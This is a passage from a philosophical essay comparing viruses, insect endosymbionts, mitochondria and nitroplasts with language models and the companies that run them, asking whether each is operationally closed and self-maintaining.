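| Standalone trained language model | Partial | Not satisfied | Partial | Not satisfied |
| Embodied adaptive machine | Expected | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Autonomous cell | Expected | Expected | Expected | Partial |

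A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. "Partial" means that the condition depends on something external, such as a host or a context. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer the entries as hypotheses to investigate, not as scores.

The first two rows of the chart are identical, but they cover only a virus "in isolation" and a model treated as a token-predicting component. The chart has no row for an infected cell, or for a model together with the data centre that runs it. López-Díaz and Gershenson say, however, that a language model could become part of a larger organization that regenerates its own working parts, in which case any claim of agency would concern the whole organization.

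Stored weights resemble a virion in that both persist without activity and both determine what other machinery does once it starts working on them. A virion does a little more to start that work. T4's tail, for example, puts the DNA into the cell, whereas a file of weights stays where it is until someone or something loads it.

A running model resembles the infected cell because instructions from elsewhere direct general-purpose equipment in both. This resemblance weakens Barandiaran and Almendros's argument against language models that the hardware is indifferent to what it processes. Ribosomes are nearly as indifferent, since they translate viral RNA as readily as the plant's own, yet the viral loop still closes.

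Ribosomes read the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus and make, among others, a protein that copies the RNA. GPUs similarly process a model's weights, but the text they produce normally does nothing to preserve or copy the weights. People copy the weights, using the same commands they would use for any other file.

Even the simplest biological replicators do more than a model does to bring about their own copying. Viroids, which are short circles of RNA that infect plants, have no genes for proteins, but Koonin and colleagues point out that they still carry structures that the host's copying enzymes recognize. If a model's usefulness counts as an equivalent because people make more copies of models they like, then so does the appeal of a popular recipe.

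The same difference affects evolution. A mutation in the gene for T4's copying enzyme can change how fast T4's DNA multiplies in the next bacterium, so some mutations spread because of their effect on copying. Copies of a deployed model are normally exact, and the next version differs because engineers have trained it differently. Moreira and López-García would play down this contrast, since they hold that cells evolve viruses much as people evolve technology. They are right that the cell does most of the work of making new viruses, but the viral gene affects its own copying without any cell having to select the mutation.

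Some programs are closer to viruses than a deployed language model is. The Ethereum contract that Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami designed makes altered copies of itself, but it needs buyers and someone to call it. Hossaini regards computer viruses as a borderline category and says that, as far as anyone knows, they do not mutate spontaneously.

A computer virus can even have a loop like the one in the tobacco plant. If users keep finding and deleting it, so that each copy lasts only a few weeks, the program survives only because existing copies make new ones. The copies and the copying then sustain each other, although the program does nothing to repair the machines it runs on. But when tobacco mosaic virus multiplies, the plant cell builds new RNA and protein, whereas a computer virus only changes the state of existing disks.

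## Obligate parasites and bacterial symbionts

Many organisms have their own ribosomes, unlike viruses, but still cannot live without others. People need vitamins they cannot make, and tapeworms need a host to digest their food. Some bacteria inside insects have lost so many genes that they probably import finished enzymes. Even in these bacteria, some components still produce one another.

### Vitamins and ready-digested food

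Humans cannot make nine of the twenty amino acids in their proteins. These amino acids are inputs, because the body uses them up when it builds the proteins. Some vitamins are closer to constraints. Vitamin B1, for example, sits in an enzyme that helps break down sugar. The vitamin briefly holds a fragment of a molecule, passes it on and can then take another. The body cannot make the vitamin, but it makes the protein around it, fits the vitamin into place and replaces the protein when it wears out.

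A person's store of vitamin B1 lasts a few weeks, while a store of B12 can last for years. How soon a person needs an outside supply therefore varies widely, even among essential nutrients.

A tapeworm has no mouth or gut. It lives in its host's intestine, where the host's enzymes digest the food, and absorbs the resulting sugars and amino acids through its skin. It also absorbs fatty acids and cholesterol, which it cannot make. The worm relies on the host for digestive enzymes it lacks, but they act on the food before the worm takes it in, much as a stove does for people who eat cooked meals.

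The worm still makes its own proteins, muscles and nerves, and the skin through which it feeds. It also makes its own ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. If its metabolism stopped, the host would go on digesting food and would soon digest the worm. The worm's processes are therefore precarious, even though the host does much for it.

### Bacteria that import ATP

Some bacteria import ready-to-use energy. *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which causes the eye disease trachoma, and *Rickettsia prowazekii*, which causes typhus, live inside other cells and take ATP from them. A protein in the bacterium's membrane brings in one molecule of ATP for each molecule it sends out of ADP, which is what remains after ATP releases its energy. The bacterium gains energy but hardly any material, like someone who exchanges a flat battery for a charged one.

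*Rickettsia* and *Chlamydia* can both make some ATP, although biologists have called them energy parasites. *Rickettsia* has genes for respiration, though not for breaking down glucose, and *Chlamydia* can get some energy from sugar. Their genomes have about 1.1 million and 1.0 million base pairs of DNA, compared with 4.6 million in *E. coli*. That is enough for them to make their own ribosomes, most of their enzymes and the protein that exchanges ATP.

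In the laboratory, *Chlamydia* needs only ATP and other nutrients to keep making proteins with its own machinery for some hours outside a host cell, although it does not multiply.

### Insect symbionts with very few genes

Aphids, leafhoppers and related insects live on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids. Bacteria inside special cells in the insects make these amino acids, and mothers pass the bacteria on through their eggs.

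In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) compare the genomes of these bacteria with the smallest designed genome that allows a bacterium to grow without other organisms. The designed genome has 531,000 base pairs, and many insect symbionts have far smaller ones. The bacterium with the designed genome gets its building blocks from a rich medium but makes all its own proteins.

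In the table below, the range for *Buchnera* comes from *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers*. The figures for *Carsonella* come from Riley, Kim and Hansen's *Genome Sequence of “Candidatus Carsonella ruddii” Strain BC* (2017), the size for *Nasuia* from Bennett, Abbà and colleagues' *Complete Genome Sequences of the Obligate Symbionts* (2016), and the figures for *Vidania* from Michalik and colleagues.

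| Organism and host | Genome (base pairs) | Protein genes | Still makes | Has lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera*, in aphids | 412,000–671,000 | 362 in a strain with 422,000 | Amino acids the aphid needs, ribosomes, most of its copying machinery | Genes for membrane lipids, many regulators and some amino acids |
| *Sukunaarchaeum*, host unknown | 238,000 | 189 genes | Ribosomes and much of the machinery that copies and reads its DNA | Nearly all recognizable metabolism |
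| *Carsonella*, in psyllids | 158,000–174,000 | 198 in the largest strain | Amino acids for the insect, ribosomes | Genes for its outer envelope, lipids and nucleotides, and parts of its gene-reading machinery |
| *Nasuia*, in leafhoppers | 112,000 | 137 | Two amino acids for the insect, ribosomes | Genes for making ATP by respiration, and for most amino acids |
| Smallest *Vidania*, in a planthopper | 50,141 | 68 with known functions | One amino acid for the insect, most ribosomal proteins | Most DNA-copying enzymes, and every enzyme that attaches amino acids to their carrier RNAs |

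*Sukunaarchaeum* shows why genome size is a poor indicator of dependence. It belongs to the archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but have a separate ancestry. Harada, Nishimura and colleagues described it in May 2025 in *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core*, after finding its DNA with that of a single-celled plankton organism. It has 189 genes, according to Europa Press' *Descubren un microorganismo con solo 189 genes* (2026).

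Its genome is larger than *Carsonella*'s, but it has almost no genes for producing energy or building blocks. Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) reports that more than half of the genome is used for replication. *Carsonella* has instead kept genes that feed its host and lost much of its ability to reproduce by itself.

*Sukunaarchaeum* therefore seems to import mostly inputs, while *Carsonella* probably imports working parts as well. If closure is about working parts, *Sukunaarchaeum* may be the more self-sufficient of the two, even though it has almost no metabolism.

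This comparison is tentative, because biologists know *Sukunaarchaeum* only from its DNA. According to *Microbe Discovered With one of The Smallest Genomes on Record* (Cockerill, 2026), a quarter of the genome encodes large membrane proteins, and its discoverers think the microbe may be a parasite. Puri López-García told Quanta Magazine that some of the microbe's unfamiliar genes might be metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition.

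### Why the genes disappear

If the host always supplies a nutrient, bacteria that have lost the ability to make it do as well as those that still can. Natural selection then stops removing mutations that damage a gene needed to make the nutrient, and later deletions remove what is left of that gene.

Useful genes can disappear too. Only a few bacteria pass from a mother to each egg, so a slightly harmful mutation can spread by luck. A standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that one new mutation eventually spreads through a population of *N* bacteria, if it changes their reproductive success by a proportion *s*:

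(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Selection removes slightly harmful mutations much less effectively in small populations than in large ones. Suppose a mutation reduces reproduction by 0.1%. In a population of 100, its chance of spreading to every member is about 0.9%, close to the 1% chance for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 10,000, its chance is about 4 in a trillion, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a mutation with no effect.

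Free-living bacteria can sometimes regain a lost gene from other bacteria. Symbionts inside insect cells rarely meet other bacteria, and Michalik and colleagues found no sign that *Vidania* or its partner *Sulcia* had gained a gene in about 263 million years. *Intracellular Bacterial Symbionts in Corals* adds that symbionts also lose genes for repairing DNA, so further damage builds up faster.

Gene loss slows when the insect needs the genes that remain. An insect whose bacteria stop making a vital amino acid leaves fewer offspring, so the defective bacteria die out. Michalik and colleagues found that further large losses tended to follow a change in the insect's diet or the arrival of other microbes. In four of the five lineages where *Vidania* had lost the most genes, *Sulcia* had disappeared.

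The two smallest *Vidania* genomes evolved separately, from an ancestor with a genome about three times their size, yet they contain nearly the same genes. This suggests that both may have lost nearly all the genes that a symbiont in these insects can do without.

### What replaces the lost functions

A symbiont may share its work with other symbionts. *Nasuia* makes two of the ten amino acids its leafhopper host needs, and *Sulcia* makes the other eight. In some cicadas, the symbiont *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages, each with only some of the original genes. Michalik and colleagues say these lineages appear to exchange what their genes produce. If so, the lineages together can produce parts that a single *Hodgkinia* cell cannot make on its own.

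The insect can also supply finished proteins. Gruber (2019), in *What's in a name?*, describes a gene that an ancestor of the pea aphid acquired from a bacterium other than *Buchnera*. The aphid now uses the gene to make a protein that goes into *Buchnera*.

For most lost functions, the evidence is less direct. *E. coli* uses more than 30 genes to copy its DNA, and *Vidania* genomes retain two to eight of them. Michalik and colleagues infer that insect proteins probably start or regulate the copying, while *Vidania*'s own enzymes do much of the rest. The smallest strains also have no genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to their carrier RNAs, so they need help with that too.

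*Cicada Endosymbionts Have tRNAs That Are Correctly Processed* shows that a bacterium can lack a gene and still have that gene's function carried out. The transfer RNAs in two cicada symbionts mature correctly, although the bacteria lack some of the genes for processing them. The insect, the other symbiont or a remaining bacterial enzyme may compensate for the missing genes, but the correct processing alone doesn't show which.

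Some symbionts cannot make their own boundary. In *A bacterial endosymbiont with a highly reduced genome*, Leprich, Aaron and colleagues (2026) studied *Tremblaya*, which lives in mealybugs and has no recognizable genes for lipids, cell walls or the proteins that span membranes. They mapped a whole insect cell and found that about 53% of its mitochondria, the structures that produce most of its ATP, were in contact with *Tremblaya*. Similar contacts carry lipids between other parts of animal cells, so the contacts with *Tremblaya* may help maintain its envelope.

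*How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* (McCutcheon, Garber et al., 2024) describes a tipping point at which symbionts lose many of their genes for making proteins and the ability to build an envelope. A symbiont past this point is unlikely to meet the definition of autopoiesis, which requires a system to produce its own boundary, but it can still be operationally closed.

The smallest *Vidania* genomes still contain genes for ribosomal RNA, for 35 or 38 ribosomal proteins and for parts of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The polymerase makes the RNA that ribosomes need, and the ribosomes make the polymerase's proteins, so each is a constraint on the other's production. The loop depends on the insect at several points, but Montévil and Mossio's definition allows outside constraints.

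The loop also seems precarious. Two separate *Vidania* lineages have kept these genes while losing most others, which suggests the insect does not supply their products. If *Vidania* stopped making them, its existing ribosomes would eventually wear out, even if the insect kept supplying everything it does now.

### One missing part or many

One possible criterion, which amounts to Rosen's strict standard, is that a system is not closed if even one indispensable constraint comes from outside. *Carsonella* almost certainly fails, because it lacks the genes for essential parts of its envelope. Humans also fail, because they cannot make vitamin B12. Even *E. coli* fails if we apply the rule literally, because many of its enzymes hold a metal ion that takes part in the reaction without being used up, and no cell can make iron or zinc.

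A defender of this threshold could count only imports of finished working parts against a system. A human body builds B12 into enzymes whose proteins it makes itself, and *E. coli* does the same with metals, so both would pass. *Carsonella* would still fail if it imported whole enzymes or ready-made membrane.

But so would a person with type 1 diabetes, who cannot make insulin. Insulin controls how the body uses sugar without becoming part of the sugar, and a person with none soon dies. It is hard to believe that a body stops being operationally closed when its pancreas stops making one hormone, while the heart, lungs, liver and nearly everything else still maintain one another.

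The threshold is useful for determining whether a system could continue on raw materials and energy alone. *Carsonella* could not, and neither could the person with diabetes. But a network can need outside help and still contain parts that sustain one another.

Under the alternative criterion, closure weakens by degrees as more constraints come from outside. A human body is then strongly closed, whether or not it relies on supplied insulin. *Buchnera* is less closed, and *Carsonella* less still. This seems closer to the biology but is hard to quantify. The smallest *Vidania* strains have about two-thirds as many ribosomal protein genes as *E. coli*, at most about a quarter as many genes for copying DNA, and no genes for the twenty enzymes that attach amino acids to carrier RNAs. An average of the three would depend on the weight given to each function.

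Counting parts can also mislead. A cell that makes 19 of those 20 enzymes scores 95%, but it cannot make most proteins without the last one. A missing gene doesn't prove that a part comes from outside either, because some symbionts may manage with simpler machinery. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* (Ametaj, 2026) proposes a closure index for living systems, but none of the values in the paper come from measurements.

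Biologists have a similar disagreement about when a symbiont becomes an organelle, a permanent part of its host's cell. According to Gruber, Eva Nowack would call a symbiont an organelle once it can no longer survive without proteins encoded by its host, provided that the host inherits it and benefits from it. Patrick Keeling and John Archibald think no dividing line will ever be completely unambiguous.

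Another weakness of the graded criterion is that a system could make many of its parts without any of them forming a loop. A factory might buy one machine, use it to make a second, and use the second to make a third. It would make two-thirds of its machines, but none would help make the machine that made it. A degree of closure is therefore meaningful only if the system contains a closed loop. With that condition, *Carsonella* counts as weakly closed and a human being as strongly closed, and neither loses its closure because of one missing part.

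Weak closure may still not be enough for a point of view, because Di Paolo and Thompson also require self-regulation. *RNA polymerases in strict endosymbiont bacteria with extreme genome reduction* reports that such symbionts have lost all the proteins that normally switch bacterial genes on or off by acting at the start of a gene. Other kinds of regulation may remain, or the insect may do the regulating. But *Carsonella* is probably much less able than *E. coli* to respond to changes in its own condition, even though its ribosomes and polymerase still sustain each other.

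### Is software the far end of the series?

A program depends on electricity roughly as *Chlamydia* depends on imported ATP. But *Chlamydia* makes the protein that brings the ATP in, whereas a factory makes the server's power supply, processor, memory and cooling system. The program makes none of its physical working parts and does not rebuild those it receives.

Bacteria, like software, start with parts they did not make, so this alone does not keep software from being operationally closed. When a bacterium divides, each new cell gets some of the old cell's ribosomes. The new cells then make more, so after several generations most of the ribosomes are new. A program, however, can run on the same server for years without replacing any transistors.

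If outsiders stopped delivering finished parts but still supplied energy and raw materials, the smallest *Vidania* would soon struggle to survive because it could no longer attach amino acids to their carrier RNAs. An ordinary server might run for years before it needed a spare part. The program looks more independent than the bacterium by this measure only because chips last much longer than enzymes.

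If outsiders continued all their deliveries but *Vidania* stopped making its own parts, it would run down as its ribosomes and polymerase wore out. The same change would not affect the program, because it makes no parts for itself. This comparison is more relevant because it tests for precariousness.

One could object that software is the far end of the same series. If an organism remains closed after losing its lipid genes, and then its carrier-RNA enzymes and most of its copying machinery, it may seem arbitrary to say that closure ends when it loses the last part. On the graded criterion, software might have a very low degree of closure rather than none.

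The biological series does not support this. Michalik and colleagues suggest that, with enough help from its insect host, a symbiont could theoretically survive with three genes, two for ribosomal RNA and one for a protein with some other function. The insect would have to supply the ribosomal proteins and the enzymes that copy and read the DNA. The symbiont's ribosomes would still make one protein. If that protein made an amino acid for the insect, it would help maintain the ribosomes only by keeping the insect alive.

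Each step between *Vidania* and this imaginary symbiont may be small, but one of them removes an arrow that the last loop inside the bacterium depends on, and the loop breaks. Software that makes no hardware is already past that point with respect to its physical parts.

Two programs that restart each other after crashes can still form a closed loop, but that loop does not belong in the series because it keeps activities going without making the parts that carry them out. *Vidania* makes at least some of its own parts.

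## Mitochondria and other organelles

Human mitochondria have lost nearly as many genes as the imaginary symbiont with only three genes left. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that entered another cell more than 1.5 billion years ago. They still have their own DNA, but in humans it has only 37 genes: two for ribosomal RNA, 22 for the transfer RNAs that carry amino acids, and 13 for proteins. The rest of the cell makes nearly everything else in the mitochondria, which in return make most of the ATP the cell uses for energy.

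This makes the mitochondrion a better comparison than a parasite for some software. A program might get all its working parts from outside and still be essential to the larger system.

### How a bacterium became part of the cell

When bacteria broke open inside their host, pieces of their DNA sometimes ended up in the host's chromosomes. A gene copied this way was of no use to the surviving bacteria until they could import its protein. They could then lose their own copy, as insect symbionts lose genes they no longer need. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) reports that no mitochondrial genome now encodes more than 66 proteins.

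Bacteria have machines that move proteins out through their membranes, but these cannot simply run in reverse, and mitochondria use different machines to bring proteins in. Ribosomes elsewhere in the cell make a protein with an extra stretch at one end that serves as an address label. Receptors on the mitochondrion's outer membrane bind to the label, and a channel called TOM lets the protein through. Another channel, TIM23, moves it across the inner membrane or inserts it into that membrane. Biologists have not found a bacterial ancestor for the protein at the centre of TOM.

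The host probably began sending proteins into the bacteria before the bacteria needed them. In the sequence that Sørensen and colleagues find plausible, the host first sends in proteins that help it control the bacterium. One of these happens to do the same job as a bacterial protein, so the bacterium can lose its own gene for that job. It then depends on the imported protein.

The host also gained control over when the bacterium divides. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives in insect guts, may show an early stage of this. Each cell contains one bacterium, which divides just before its host does. Researchers have found seven host proteins in or around the bacterium, including three where it splits. Two of these three resemble proteins that help mitochondria or chloroplasts divide.

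The rest of the cell supplies almost all the replacement parts for human mitochondria. *Proteomics as a Tool for the Study of Mitochondrial Proteome* reports that over 1,100 mitochondrial proteins come from genes in the nucleus. Mitochondria make only 13 themselves, about 1% of the total, and all 13 belong to the machinery that makes ATP. Even the proteins in their own ribosomes are imported. The imported proteins also differ between tissues. According to *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells*, fewer than half of the proteins in a standard inventory occur in all 14 of the human tissues it covers.

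### Two younger organelles

Two other bacteria began the same transition much later. The figures for them in the table come from Sørensen and colleagues.

| Organelle | Age in years | DNA (base pairs) | Proteins imported | Genes moved to the nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mitochondrion | More than 1.5 billion | About 16,600 | More than 1,100 | Probably hundreds |
| Chromatophore, in an amoeba | 90–140 million | About 1 million | Hundreds | About 60 |
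| Nitroplast, in a marine alga | About 91 million | About 1.4 million | More than 350 | None found |

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* lives by photosynthesis, which takes place in two compartments called chromatophores, descended from a cyanobacterium, a kind of photosynthetic bacterium. To find out where two photosynthetic proteins are made, researchers tracked newly made proteins with a radioactive label while blocking either the chromatophore's ribosomes or the amoeba's. They found that the amoeba's ribosomes make both proteins, which then join others made inside the chromatophore to form one working complex.

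Later work found hundreds more imported proteins, most of them from the amoeba's own genes. One is DNA ligase, which joins pieces of newly copied DNA. Elhai (2026), in *Genomes of N2-fixing endosymbionts of unicellular eukaryotes and host-independence*, describes it as essential for copying the chromatophore's DNA.

The nitroplast turns nitrogen gas into a form that the alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* can use. According to the Advanced Light Source, the California X-ray facility where researchers imaged the alga, the discovery began in 1998, when Jonathan Zehr found DNA from an unknown nitrogen-fixing bacterium in Pacific seawater. Biologists named the bacterium UCYN-A and long regarded it as a symbiont. Zehr's group then noticed that its size relative to its host is roughly the same in different forms of the alga, as an organelle's would be.

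Two further findings led the group to call UCYN-A an organelle in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024). X-ray images of cells at different stages showed UCYN-A dividing in step with the alga's other organelles. An analysis of its proteins found more than 350 that came from the alga's genes, and many filled gaps left by genes UCYN-A had lost. One, for example, is an enzyme that bacteria need to start making a protein. Of the imported proteins, 62% had a similar stretch at one end, which probably directs them to UCYN-A. Oliver Caspari, a molecular biologist in Bonn, told Buehler of *Science News* that protein import was "really the smoking gun".

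Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), in *Living together*, accept the nitroplast as a genuine organelle, the fourth to evolve from a bacterium after mitochondria, chloroplasts and the chromatophore. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* uses the more cautious term "organelle-like" and notes that nobody has found genes from UCYN-A in the alga's nucleus. The alga can also lose its nitroplast in the laboratory if the water contains enough nitrogen compounds.

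### Criteria for an organelle

Whether the missing gene transfer matters depends on how an organelle is defined. In 1985 Thomas Cavalier-Smith and John Lee proposed that a symbiont becomes an organelle when some of its genes have moved to the nucleus and it imports the proteins made from them. Read strictly, this definition excludes the nitroplast because it lacks that gene transfer.

Sørensen and colleagues think it does not matter where the genes came from. They call a symbiont genetically integrated if imported proteins have replaced essential ones it used to make. A symbiont that receives only nutrients and other small molecules is metabolically integrated, and should in theory be able to live outside its host if someone supplied the right molecules. Their distinction is close to the one between working parts and inputs.

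The number of imported proteins is by itself a poor guide to whether bacteria have become organelles. The legume *Medicago truncatula* makes about 700 small proteins that control the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in its roots. Some enter the bacteria, enlarge them and stop them from dividing. But the proteins don't replace anything the bacteria have lost, and the same kinds of bacteria can live in soil without a plant. Sørensen and colleagues therefore don't count these bacteria as organelles.

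Gruber prefers a criterion based on inheritance, which he calls sexual symbiont integration. Two partners are fully integrated if only as a unit can they mix their genes with those of other individuals and split into new species. They then count as one species, and the former symbiont is an organelle. Mitochondria meet this criterion, and Gruber thinks the chromatophore does too. He is more hesitant about insect symbionts, because some insects have replaced one symbiont with another. Full integration also requires that neither partner can do without the other, so an alga that can lose its nitroplast is a doubtful case.

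These criteria measure dependence and shared inheritance. An organelle could meet all of them whether or not its own processes keep one another going.

### The four questions inside the cell

The main processes in a mitochondrion are respiration, ATP production, protein import and the synthesis of 13 proteins of its own. Some of these processes run in cycles. Respiration pumps protons out across the inner membrane, and they flow back through an enzyme that uses the flow to make ATP. But nearly all the enzymes that channel these cycles come from elsewhere in the cell, so the cycles alone do not show closure of constraints.

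The loop that renews those enzymes runs through the whole cell. Ribosomes outside the mitochondrion make its enzymes, which help to make ATP, and the ribosomes use the energy from ATP to make more enzymes. In *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025) use this kind of mutual dependence, not physical location, to decide what is internal to a living system. The mitochondrion is clearly internal to the cell by this criterion, while a bacterium inside someone's body may be external. Fire can be an internal component of a savannah if the plants promote burning and the burning lets them regrow.

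Most human cells die if their mitochondria fail. Red blood cells survive without them, but they cannot make new proteins either and last only about four months. Gruber also mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors lost their mitochondria altogether. Mitochondria, in turn, depend on the rest of the cell for both inputs and working parts. Extracted mitochondria can go on making ATP for some hours if given fuel and oxygen, but they run down because nothing replaces their enzymes.

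On the usual organizational reading, closure belongs to the cell, and the mitochondrion contributes to it, because Montévil and Mossio count only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints as closed. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* takes a similar view of the biology, describing the host and its endosymbiont as parts of "a novel entity" and no longer as separate organisms.

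### Closure within closure

The rule implies that a liver cell is not closed either, because it is part of a larger closed system, the body. Yet the cell's membrane and metabolism maintain each other much as a bacterium's do, and biologists have kept some human cells dividing in dishes for decades. Montévil and Mossio suggest that one can still draw boundaries within a larger system between organisms that depend directly on one another.

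If closure can be nested in this way, a cell's closure does not rule out closure in its organelles. Under López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure, the cell and the mitochondrion are different targets and need separate tests.

The mitochondrion has at least one good candidate for a loop of its own. TOM's central protein is barrel-shaped. New copies enter through existing TOM channels, and another protein complex, SAM, inserts them into the outer membrane. SAM's central protein is also a barrel that enters through TOM, so each complex is needed to make more of the other.

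Ribosomes elsewhere in the cell make the proteins for both machines but cannot put them in place, so import and fitting would both stop once the existing machines wore out. By Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, the two processes form a closed and precarious loop. This helps explain why a cell cannot build a mitochondrion from scratch and can only enlarge and divide the ones it has.

A second loop is not precarious, although it looks as good an example as the first. The mitochondrion's ribosomes make parts of the respiratory machinery. Respiration keeps the inner membrane electrically charged, and the charge helps pull in proteins, including those the ribosomes are made of. However, some human cells can live in the laboratory without mitochondrial DNA if the medium contains the right nutrients. Their mitochondria cannot respire, but they keep the membrane charged by using ATP that the rest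 of the cell makes from sugar, so import continues. The rest of the cell plays the same role here as the electric pump did for the fish in the pond.

A mitochondrion therefore seems to have a little closure of its own inside the cell's much greater closure. El-Hani and colleagues suggest expressing the difference by comparing the number of constraints in a system's closed set with the number that only connect it to other systems. Nobody has counted these for a mitochondrion, but it would surely be far more open than the cell by this measure.

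### A function without closure

Mitochondria matter to the cell because they supply ATP, not because of the small loop in their import machinery. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define a biological function by a part's place in a closed, self-maintaining system. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps maintain the body, which maintains the heart.

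A part can have a function in this sense without being closed itself. The chromatophores of *Paulinella* cannot multiply without a DNA ligase that the host cell sends into them, but the ligase is a single protein and contains no network of processes that keep one another going.

The same holds for software. Suppose a larger system, such as a company, maintained itself, kept a language model running and would collapse without it. The model would have a function in that system, provided the definition of function extends beyond living things. Showing that the model was also closed would still require finding processes within it that sustain one another. If closure gives a system stakes, this example so far establishes them only for the company.

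It is also unclear whether such a larger system could be closed. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that symbioses and ecosystems might be closed, but think closure outside biology is "highly unlikely".

Software can also have closure without a function. The two programs that restart each other after crashes would form a closed loop even if nobody had any use for them.

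Most models are also much less important to the organizations that use them than mitochondria are to cells. A human cell usually dies without mitochondria, whereas most organizations could replace a given model with another one or with people. Removing the model would change how the organization worked without stopping it, which in Di Paolo and Thompson's terms is only a contextual effect.

Mitochondria can be replaced, just as one language model can be replaced by another, so replaceability does not explain the difference between them. Fertility doctors can move the nucleus of one woman's egg into a donor's egg, and nearly all the child's mitochondria then come from the donor. The child's cells need mitochondria, but these don't have to come from the mother. An organization could likewise come to need a language model without needing any particular one.

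How much an organization needs a model also depends on what else is available, as the alga's need for its nitroplast depends on the nitrogen in the water. An office that still employs the people who used to do the work can switch the model off, but an office that dismissed them years ago may have to stop working without the model if nobody else knows how to do the work.

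## A company together with its software, staff and data centres

An office that cannot work without a language model could count the model as one of its working parts. One could also count the office as a working part of the model. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional writer makes this reversal for machines in general. He considers the objection that machines can never resemble living things because they have no reproductive system. He replies that nearly every machine is made by other machines, and that anything that systematically makes another machine has a reproductive system.

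People make the machines reproduce, but red clover also cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen. The clover still has a reproductive system, and the bee is part of it. The writer asks why people should not be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

The example shows that reproduction can depend on another species, so we can't rule out that software is closed just because some of the processes that maintain it run through people. But closure is about keeping oneself going, which is different from reproducing, since a mule can keep itself alive but cannot reproduce.

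The bee also does little of the work. It moves pollen between flowers, while the clover grows the flowers, the seeds, and the roots and leaves that feed them. By contrast, the builders of a Victorian steam engine did almost all the work of making it, from smelting the iron to fitting the boiler.

A bee that pollinates clover can be called part of the clover's reproductive system, but the clover can equally be called part of the bee's digestive system, because its nectar feeds the bee. Likewise, calling engineers part of a program's reproductive system doesn't settle whether that system belongs to the program or to the engineers. It only suggests that a larger system may contain both, and that this larger system might be closed.

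### The loop through revenue

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October and November 2026 before a planned sale of shares. The accounts show how far the models' earnings cover their upkeep. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts.

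Revenue therefore covered about 97% of that quarter's operating expenses, which included $2 billion in non-cash charges linked to matching employees' donations. By contrast, the agents in OpenLife earned only enough for a few days.

However, Anthropic's bills are growing. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be 4 × $17 billion = $68 billion, slightly less than that sum even before paying staff. Either revenue must keep growing, as it has so far, or investors and lenders must make up the difference.

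To test for precariousness, suppose the customers left and everything else stayed the same. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If it spent $17.5 billion a quarter, that would last a little over eight quarters. The company's activities are therefore not precarious over one year, but they are over five, unless investors would keep funding a model that nobody bought.

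A second loop runs through the company's code. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. The filing does not define a contribution, so one could be a single line or a large set of changes. Claude also helps with experiments, training data and safety audits for later models. EFE's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) puts Claude's share of the work to develop new models at 26%, up from nothing in February.

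Anthropic calls this closing the loop, but the phrase describes a weaker condition than operational closure. Helping to build its successor does not keep a model running. However, some of the code Claude writes presumably goes into the software that schedules, monitors and restarts Claude, and that code does help to keep it running.

Whether Claude's help is an enabling condition depends on whether the engineers could manage without it. They wrote this kind of code themselves a few years ago. But each engineer now contributes, on average, more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and a company can end up with more software than its staff could maintain by hand. The software would then stop working properly if Claude stopped maintaining it.

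Most of the other links still depend on people. Customers choose whether to buy. Managers sign the contracts for chips and power and decide what to train. Engineers direct and check the code. Factory workers make the hardware parts, and technicians replace them when they break.

If the staff stopped working, Claude would stop running once enough machines had failed, if not sooner. If Claude stopped, the company would lose most of its revenue and could no longer pay the staff. The company's activities therefore enable one another, and they form a closed network by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. That network includes the staff, so the closed system is the company, not Claude alone.

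### A system made of communications

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that a company's staff are part of it. According to *Niklas Luhmann's Adoption of The Teory of Autopoietic Systems* (2005), he held that a mind produces itself by producing thoughts, and a social system by producing communications. In his view, human beings belong to a social system's environment, not to the system itself.

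In a company, for example, an order leads to an invoice, the invoice to a payment, and a late payment to a reminder. The accountant's private opinion of the customer plays no part in this sequence until she writes it down.

*From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) explains how such a system can be closed and still dependent. Luhmann says that communication would be impossible without minds, although minds cannot communicate. He calls the relation between minds and communication structural coupling, which means that two closed systems affect each other without either becoming part of the other. Language couples minds to society because a sentence can prompt a thought in the listener without transferring the speaker's own thought.

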